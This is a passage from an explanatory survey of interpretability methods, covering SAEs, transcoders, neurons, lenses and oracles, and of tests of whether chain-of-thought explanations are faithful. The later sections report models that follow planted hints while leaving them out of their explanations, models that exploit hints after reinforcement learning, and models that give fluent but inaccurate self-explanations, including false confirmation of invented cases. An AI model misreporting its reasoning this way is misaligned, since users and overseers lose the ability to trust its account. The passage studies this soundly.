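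Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested how well explanation methods could be used to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. For integrated gradients, using each input's minimum as the baseline generally worked better than using zeros, but there was no way to know that in advance. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

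The theorem doesn't apply to deleting words, because it assumes inputs with more than a few possible values, and a word is either present or absent. The same kind of ambiguity still arises. A classifier that added 0.30 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.20 for C to a starting score of 0.10 would have the same Shapley values as the one in the example, but deleting A would lower its score by 0.30 instead of 0.05.

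The theorem leaves several things possible. These methods recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly, and gradients correctly describe the effect of a sufficiently small change. A user with a specific question can also test it directly by changing the input and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would show whether a model with a known limit on how fast its output can change is sensitive to a group of ten pixels, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 per cent. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this is practical only for narrow questions. For example, a few runs with and without a particular sentence in a prompt will often be enough to tell whether it changed the answer.

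## Looking inside the network

Running a prompt with and without a sentence can show that the sentence changed the answer, but not what the network did with it. To find that out, an investigator has to work with the network's internals, usually in five steps:

1. Record the activations while the network processes an input.
2. Decompose them into parts that might each stand for one concept.
3. Label the parts.
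4. Trace how the parts influence one another and the output.
5. Intervene on the parts, to test whether they have the effects that the explanation claims.

Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. The first four steps produce a hypothesis about the network, and the fifth tests it.

### Recording activations and training probes

Each layer of a Transformer adds to a token's list of numbers instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream:

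*r*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ

Here *a*ᵢ is what attention brings in from other tokens at layer *i*, and *m*ᵢ is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block that processes each token separately. Researchers usually call the MLP's hidden units the language model's neurons. Each neuron computes one number, multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream and 458,752 neurons, and all of them take new values at every token. Anyone who has the weights can easily save these values.

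The simplest way to interpret a network's activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict some property of the input. A linear probe computes *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *h* is the activation, *w* and *b* are learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a linear probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using activations from the middle of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. The probe was right 76.1 per cent of the time.

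A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. For example, a probe for apples would probably succeed on CLIP's embedding of the apple with the "iPod" label, although CLIP classified the image as an iPod. One test is to remove the probe's direction from the activation, replacing *h* with *h* − (*w*·*h*/|*w*|²)*w*, and then run the rest of the network. If the output stays the same, the network was probably not relying on that direction.

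### Decomposing activations with sparse autoencoders

Probes find only the concepts that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces candidates without such a list. It is a second network that rewrites an activation *x* as a sum of a few internal features from a large dictionary:

*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*_pre) + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_pre

The list *f* has one number for each internal feature, and most of those numbers are zero for any given input. Each column of *W*_dec is the direction of one feature, so *x̂* is a weighted sum of the active directions. In the basic version, training minimises

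‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ⱼ

with the directions held at length 1. The first term keeps the copy close to the original, while the second penalises activity in the dictionary. Raising λ gives explanations with fewer parts and a worse copy.

In the two-unit layer that stored city names, dates and program code, city and date at strength 1 each gave the same activation as city and date at strength 2 each plus code at strength 1. Both combinations reproduce the activation exactly, but the first has a penalty of 2λ and the second 5λ, so training favours the first. That is the right choice if concepts seldom occur together. If the text did contain all three concepts at the strengths in the second combination, the SAE would detect city and date but miss code.

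GPT-4 was one of the first very large models studied with this method. In June 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* how they trained an SAE with 16 million internal features on GPT-4's activations. To measure what the SAE missed, they replaced *x* with the reconstruction *x̂* and ran the rest of the model. GPT-4's prediction error rose to about that of a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Even 16 million features therefore left out a good deal of what GPT-4 was using, and an explanation built only from them would have described a noticeably weaker model.

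SAEs have other faults besides reconstruction error. The investigator chooses the dictionary size, and a larger dictionary may split a single concept into several narrower features. A specific feature can also absorb cases that belong to a general one. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because a separate snake feature already covers it. An investigator who relied on the first feature's label would wrongly conclude that the network had not represented the initial letter. SAEs trained on networks with random weights can also produce features that look interpretable, so such features are weak evidence of what a network has learned.

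### Labelling the parts

An SAE feature or a neuron has no built-in label. Researchers usually label one by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and asking a person or a language model what those passages have in common.

OpenAI automated this in 2023, using GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description. Then, given only the description, it predicted the neuron's activations on other text. The description's score was how closely those predictions matched the real values. Most descriptions scored poorly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, puts the share of neurons that counted as interpretable at about 1.7 per cent on the most generous measure. Cammarata started the project at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

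A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, or that the description missed it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, gives a clear example of the second case in Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron raises the probability of "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Passwords and Gospels look unrelated, and labels based only on the text before the activation will miss that the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases.

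The labelling tools have improved a lot since 2023. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe each neuron. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which reports the work, is Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, since random text will seldom be about the same subject. A harder test was to switch the neuron off and replace its activations with values simulated from the description. At high activations, this undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage. The agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Because a label can fit the top ten examples without predicting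 anything else, someone judging a supplied label should ask for tests like the last two.

### Tracing connections with transcoders

SAE features describe the state of the network at one point. To explain how one state led to the next, researchers need a readable account of the computation in between. For MLPs, they get this from transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input using a few internal features, so it can stand in for the MLP.

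Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With *x*ˡ for the residual stream at layer *l*, the features and the predicted MLP output are:

*a*ˡ = JumpReLU(*W*ˡ_enc *x*ˡ)

*ŷ*ˡ = Σ *W*_dec^(*k*→*l*) *a*ᵏ, summed over layers *k* = 1 to *l*

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The Anthropic team trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of the time.

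Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder produces a "replacement model". For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easy ones. Even so, a replacement that gives a different answer half the time isn't good enough for explaining one particular answer.

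Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model for each prompt. They add back the reconstruction error at every layer and token, and freeze the attention patterns and a scaling step at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The correction guarantees this match, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. When the error terms are large, much of the computation is in parts that have no label.

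Freezing these steps makes every direct connection between features linear, so the input to a feature is the sum of its incoming connections. The connection from feature *s* to feature *t* has strength *a*ₛ*w*, where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* and *w* is the weight between them. For example, activations of 2 and 3 with weights of 0.4 and −0.1 contribute 0.8 and −0.3, or 0.5 together. These connections form an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software keeps only the nodes and connections that most influence the output. The default settings cut the number of nodes tenfold and reduce the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, and a researcher groups and reads them by hand.

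In one case, the model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates features that promote its first letter in the right position, and these strengthen a feature that promotes the whole token "DAG". Other features, which detect that the text is inside an acronym and that the acronym starts with N, also raise the probability of "DAG". This explanation is much more specific than a heat map over the four words could be.

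"National" has almost no influence in the graph, although its initial is why the model should not begin with N again. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends. The method takes attention patterns as given, so it can trace information from one token to another but can't explain why the model moved it. The index of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a July 2025 method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds them to the graphs.

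The graphs often fail to give a usable explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same team reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter. Someone who needs a particular answer explained can't choose the prompt, so they have roughly a one-in-four chance of getting a useful graph if their prompt is like the ones the team tried.

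### Intervening to test the explanation

An attribution graph predicts what will happen if a feature changes. If the graph for "DAG" is right, suppressing the "Digital" features in the original model should weaken the feature that promotes D, and in turn the answer. Ameisen and colleagues ran such tests and found that the effects were generally qualitatively consistent with their graphs, with some deviations.

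Activation patching is a more controlled intervention that copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, the prompt "The parents" should continue with "are", and "The parent" should continue with "is". The investigator runs the model on the second prompt but gives one neuron the value it had on the first. If the model now assigns "are" a higher probability than "is", that neuron helps encode whether the subject is singular or plural. Because the prompts differ only in the number of the subject, the investigator knows what information the copied value could have changed.

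To test a whole circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, replaced each outside part with its average activation over a dataset, since setting it to zero could put the network in a state it never normally reaches. They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct verb form to the incorrect one. With *m*(*M*) for that preference in the full model, *m*(*C*) with only the circuit working, *m*(rest) with only the circuit switched off, and *m*(∅) with everything switched off, the two scores are:

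faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

completeness = (*m*(rest) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. (This completeness is unrelated to the property of integrated gradients with the same name.) Suppose the model's preference is 4 with the full network on, 0 with everything off, 3.6 with only the circuit on, and 2 with only the circuit off. Faithfulness then looks excellent at 0.9, but the completeness score is 0.5, because the rest of the network can still do the task half as well as the full model. The circuit and the rest of the network can each make up for the other's absence, like the redundant words A and B in the classifier example, so judging a circuit requires both scores.

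### Neurons or learned features

SAEs and transcoders became popular because researchers believed that individual neurons mixed too many concepts to interpret. Several groups challenged that belief in 2026. If they are right, researchers can study neurons directly, without training a second network or introducing its reconstruction error.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. In a sentence that begins "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb must agree with "athlete", not the nearer "managers". They ranked the neurons or features by attribution, kept the top ones as a circuit, and gave each circuit two scores on new sentences. About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and with about 200 both scores were nearly perfect. These counts treat the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two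 neurons. SAE features did no better at the same circuit size.

Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs over neurons, which Arora and colleagues attribute to two choices. First, researchers had measured the MLP's output, which already mixes the neurons' contributions together. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the ranking had relied on integrated gradients, which is noisy in deep networks. Switching to RelP, which makes one backward pass through a linear approximation of the network, removed the remaining difference. In another test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, such as the state, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

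These results show that a few neurons can control a behaviour. Cammarata claims more broadly that most neurons also have a meaning people can state. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata argues that many apparently unrelated jobs grew from a common origin. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The percentages depend, as Cammarata grants, on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing, so the 90 per cent figure is only a rough impression.

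Tigges and colleagues offer firmer evidence. At each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations among the neurons they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that far outweighed the others, though the researchers acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. A neuron could still represent one concept in a chemistry text and another in a recipe, so an investigator may need to know the context to interpret it.

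*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), also by Shone and Dunlap, reports that chosen neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. The neurons usually detect harmful text better than keyword searches but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The main objection is that larger models need more neurons, even though they need a smaller share of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons 23 open models needed at each token, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the count rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The count rose much less in some families, only 1.4-fold in Granite, though those families also covered a narrower range of sizes. The analysis also disputes Goodfire's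 headline figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many alternative MLPs. Goodfire's test left out one MLP that is always active. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8 to about 18 per cent, or to 12 per cent if all the neurons are ranked together.

A list of 286,000 neurons would not be an explanation, even if every neuron were perfectly labeled. This doesn't contradict the result with 100 neurons, because that circuit explains a single contrast, such as "is" versus "are", while the larger figure covers everything the model needs to predict ordinary text. Neurons look promising for narrow questions, but neither side has shown that anyone can understand a whole model through them.

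In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the findings would hold on gibberish, on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, and on jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards). People most need explanations when a model does something unexpected, so a neuron's behaviour on typical text may be a poor guide. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports three researchers' reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. All three spoke before the technical paper appeared in November.

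Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two. She expects concepts to overlap in the residual stream, where space is limited, but not in the neurons, where overlap would cause too much interference. Neurons would then be readable, but their connections would still be hard to trace because signals between them pass through the residual stream. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe a related problem with learned features. Even with a perfect dictionary, signals between features would pass through the residual stream, which can create large weights between features that are never active together. Anyone who read those weights as a wiring diagram would find connections with no function. Measuring effects on real inputs, as attribution graphs and interventions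 do, avoids some of this problem.

### SHAP applied to internal features

The attribution methods for words and pixels also work on internal features. An investigator can estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to a negative review score, just as they would for the word "dreadful". Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether such attributions are faithful. They took an SAE with 32,768 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small, trained probes on those features to classify film reviews, and computed SHAP values for the probes' outputs. They then changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

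SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80, but much less with the measured effects. Across 116 features, the correlation between the size of SHAP's values and the size of the effects was 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. The correlations for direction, meaning whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful", were slightly negative and not statistically significant. The linear probe's raw weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41, but failed to predict size.

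In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. Some edits added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, and others deleted the only sentiment word. They then measured how well the attributions picked out the features whose activation had changed, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions.

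The formula suggests a reason. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.05, because it is usually inactive. If an inserted word raises its activation to 3, its SHAP value is 2 × 2.95 = 5.9. If a deletion leaves its activation at 0, its SHAP value is 2 × −0.05 = −0.1, which is hard to distinguish from the values of thousands of other inactive features. SHAP compares the sentence with the average sentence, in which that feature is inactive too. To measure the effect of a missing word, an investigator should use the sentence with the word as the baseline.

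The study covers one small model, one layer and one task. The SHAP values also explain the probe, while the interventions measure GPT-2's preference between two words. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in how the probe and GPT-2 use the features, rather than from a flaw in SHAP. The result is still a reason for caution when using a probe to explain a model.

### Turning activations into words

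A graph of labelled features takes an expert hours to read, and researchers have become more interested in methods that produce words directly. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of decomposing models completely to research that can help with safety now. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only the text may miss it.

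The lens is the simplest of these methods. It takes a model's activations and returns something a person can partly read, usually a ranking of tokens (mischief, 2026, *the logit lens zoo*). The original logit lens treats an activation from the middle of the network as though it were the final one and converts it to token probabilities. This works badly in early layers, where activations are not yet in the form the last step requires. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may not have written. A Jacobian is a table of how much each later activation value changes when each earlier one changes slightly. Averaging it over many positions in many texts gives one fixed conversion for each layer. Gurnee and colleagues also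 intervened on the representations they found to see whether the model was using them.

The J-lens uses an average, which can be wrong for an individual case. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt it. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and learns how much weight to give each, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad groups. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens, but it still produces a ranked list of tokens. If "Texas" appears in the list while a model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the investigator has to infer its role.

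An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in full sentences. A user might ask, "What is the model about to do?" or "Does it think this is a test?" Adam Karvonen and colleagues named these systems in *Activation Oracles* (2025). They found that an oracle could recover facts a model had learned in further training, even when the prompt did not mention those facts and the oracle had never trained on activations from a model modified in this way.

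An oracle's fluent answers can mislead, because it can produce a plausible sentence whether or not the activations support it. It may also infer the prompt from the activations and then guess the answer, as any good language model could from the prompt alone. For example, if a model refuses to help with a burglary, an oracle might report that the model "recognised a crime" simply because that is the obvious explanation.

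To check for this, investigators can give another language model only the prompt and ask it the same question. If its answers are as accurate as the oracle's, access to the activations has added nothing. They can also give the oracle activations from an unrelated prompt and see whether its answer changes. Or they can train a secret into a model and ask the oracle for it, as Karvonen and colleagues did. This provides a known correct answer, but only for the kind of secret they planted. The best way to check the oracle's answer about a particular output is to intervene on the model. If the oracle reports that the model refused because it recognised a crime, the investigator can find a direction for that concept with a probe or a lens, suppress it, and run the model again. If the model still refuses, it may have had another reason, or the investigator may have suppressed the wrong direction.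 The test therefore also needs a case in which suppressing that direction is known to change the model's behaviour.

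## Asking the model to explain itself

Using an activation oracle requires the model's weights, but anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. This second method works only for systems that write text, which excludes DALL·E and AlphaFold. A chatbot that comments on their outputs is interpreting another system from the outside.

Language models produce two kinds of self-explanation. A chain of thought is the text a model writes as its reasoning before it answers. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, often write it in a trace separate from the final answer. An after-the-fact explanation is a reason the model gives after answering. A model generates each token from the text before it, so a chain of thought can influence the answer, but an explanation written afterwards cannot.

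### Why the text need not match the computation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case from Anthropic's work with attribution graphs. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining features that calculate with features that look up rough sums, such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, as schools teach. This description is plausible but leaves out the lookup.

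Barez and colleagues argue that we should expect such mismatches. A Transformer computes many things in parallel and often reaches the same answer by several routes, while a written explanation is a single sequence of steps that can follow at most one of those routes. Yet in an automated analysis of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, 21.7 per cent relied on the text as a true account of the model's computation, as did 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

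Sarkar (2024) draws a stronger conclusion in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts more tokens. A true account of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations behind the answer, and Sarkar argues that the model cannot consult these as it writes. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to explain, and applies the term even when the user requests the answer and the reasons together. One of Sarkar's examples is the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were.

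Sarkar's premise about access is too strong. When a model writes an explanation, attention gives it access to some information about how it computed the answer, though it may not use this information, as the addition example shows. A self-explanation can also describe a model's behaviour correctly without describing its mechanism. If a model attributes a loan refusal to the applicant's income, this suggests that a higher income could have changed the decision, and anyone who can run the model again can check by changing the income. Sarkar accepts that self-explanations are useful for prompting people to think critically, but not for understanding the model. Whether they also help with understanding is an empirical question, and researchers have developed several tests that don't need access to the weights.

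### Inserting a hint

The best-known test adds something to the prompt that should not affect the answer:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those explanations mention the hint.

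Repeating the question without the hint shows how often the answer changes by chance.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for the new question. Such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 per cent on a set of reasoning tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the ordering and gave reasons for whichever option the model had picked.

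Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six types of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, it still mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. James Chua and Owain Evans, in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), nevertheless found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than ordinary ones. Barez and colleagues quote Chua and Evans's figures as 59 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model.

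Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Two flagship models from the winter of 2025–26, Qwen3.5-27B and MiniMax-M2.5, had rates of 68.3 and 73.1 per cent. The rate was much higher for hints about unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4 per cent) than for reminders of an answer the model had supposedly given before (35.5 per cent).

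These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's main judge, another language model, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure counted certain keywords as acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. On the same cases, it gave 82.6 per cent overall, and 97.3 per cent for the professor's opinion, compared with the main judge's 53.9. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the model may have been updated. A faithfulness rate from a hint test therefore means little without the wording of the hints and the scoring rule.

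Someone who reads only the model's final answer will usually not learn about the hint. In a rougher keyword count, Young found hint-related words in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. Young takes this as a sign that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but a short final answer that leaves out most of the reasoning would produce the same gap.

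Closed chatbots showed a similar problem in a medical setting. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, and added a hint that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74 to 85 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in 51 per cent of cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

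The hint test stops working when a model ignores the hints, because there are no changed answers to examine. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem. Claude Opus 4 already tended to ignore the usual hints, and Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Mayne and colleagues note in a summary of their work. The medical results suggest that more direct hints can still work on models of that generation, perhaps because the models treat a flat statement of the correct answer as information from the user rather than an opinion.

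### Altering the stated reasoning

Investigators can also test whether the written reasoning affected the answer. They edit a chain of thought by deleting a step, inserting a mistake or cutting it short, then have the model answer from the edited text. This requires an interface that lets them supply the reasoning. Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran such tests on Claude models in 2023 and found that the influence of the reasoning varied widely between tasks.

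If deleting or editing a reasoning step does not change the answer, the step may have been irrelevant, or the model may have had another way to reach the same answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", perhaps because it memorised the fact. Leave-one-out removal has the same problem with redundant words. A changed answer is also ambiguous, because the edited text may be so unlike anything the model would write that the model behaves unpredictably.

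Afolabi and colleagues adapted the test for chatbots whose reasoning they could not edit. They had each model list up to five steps, each with an exact quotation from the question, and then blacked out one quoted passage at a time in the question. Only about 10 per cent of these removals changed the answer, so the cited evidence was seldom necessary on its own. The written steps may still have affected the answers, since the team altered the question and not the reasoning.

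They also report that removals improved predictions more often than harmed them, but this depends on how they calculated the rates. ChatGPT answered 92 of the 100 questions correctly. The published figures are consistent with removals making about 5 per cent of those 92 answers wrong and correcting about 33 per cent of the other eight. The correction rate is much higher but applies to far fewer answers, so removals would have lost roughly 4.6 correct answers and gained 2.6. Accuracy did fall by about 2 points.

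In *FaithLM*, Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the model a hint that contradicts the explanation instead of deleting the explanation. They reason that the prediction should shift if the explanation is faithful, and they repeatedly revise the explanation to increase that shift. But the hint also adds new information, so a model that is sensitive to hints might change its answer even if the original explanation was wrong.

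One way to check a model's chain of thought is to look for errors that it corrects without comment. For example, a model may calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step. Something other than the written calculation must have supplied the 13. This check requires only a saved transcript, not access to the model, so an investigator can use it even on a retired model such as GPT-4.

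### When the reasoning caused the answer but left out the reason

The deletion test shows whether the model's reasoning caused its answer, while the hint test shows whether its explanation accurately describes the model. An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it but may still be accurate. For example, if a model attributes a diagnosis to the patient's age, and changing the age changes the diagnosis, the explanation has identified a real influence.

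Conversely, a chain of thought can help produce an answer while omitting something else that influenced it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) took chains of thought from three small open models that had failed the hint test: the hint had changed the answer, but the text did not mention it. They replaced the whole text with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20 per cent of the answers, and in one it changed 60 per cent. In those cases the reasoning had helped to produce the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. A model might read a professor's opinion, write only about the symptoms that fit it, and reach the professor's diagnosis from those symptoms. Deleting the text would change the diagnosis, but a reader of the text would not know that the professor's opinion had influenced it.

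Zaman and Srivastava argue that these explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short text must leave out some influences. They drew many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the hint. For one model and the professor's opinion, this chance rose to about 90 per cent with 16 attempts. For hints in the form of metadata or marked answers, more attempts hardly helped. Even a figure near 90 per cent is possible when individual explanations rarely mention the hint. If each has only a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81 per cent. A person judging a single explanation would still have only a 10 per cent chance of seeing the hint mentioned. Leaving out whatever decided the answer is a serious fault, whether it is called incompleteness or unfaithfulness.

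The tests disagree often enough that researchers have built benchmarks for them, including FaithCoT-Bench and Causal Diagnosticity. For most users, whether the description is accurate matters more than whether the text caused the answer. Mayne and colleagues expect accuracy to matter even more as models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### Changing a concept in the question

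Hints are artificial, and people usually want to know how the real contents of a prompt affected the answer. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time, citing age, traits and skills. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70 per cent of the time, but the explanations never mentioned gender.

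Matton and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a score. For each concept *C* in a question *x*, they measure how much changing it affects the answers, and how often the explanations imply that it mattered:

CE(*x*, *C*) = average over new values *c*′ of *D*_KL( P(answer | *x* with *C* = *c*′) ‖ P(answer | *x*) )

EE(*x*, *C*) = average, over the original and new values, of P(the explanation implies that *C* had an effect)

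*F*(*x*) = the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in *x*

*D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. A faithfulness score *F* of 1 means the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects, and a negative score means they tend to mention the wrong ones.

One of their questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model must decide who is "generally incompetent", and "Undetermined" is one of the options.

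| Concept | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| What they signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answers, and never their wealth, which affected them most. The correlation between its two columns is −0.50. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical model also draws on the other questions. Their 90 per cent interval runs from −0.92 to 0.28, so a score for a single question is very uncertain, even with 50 answers to each version.

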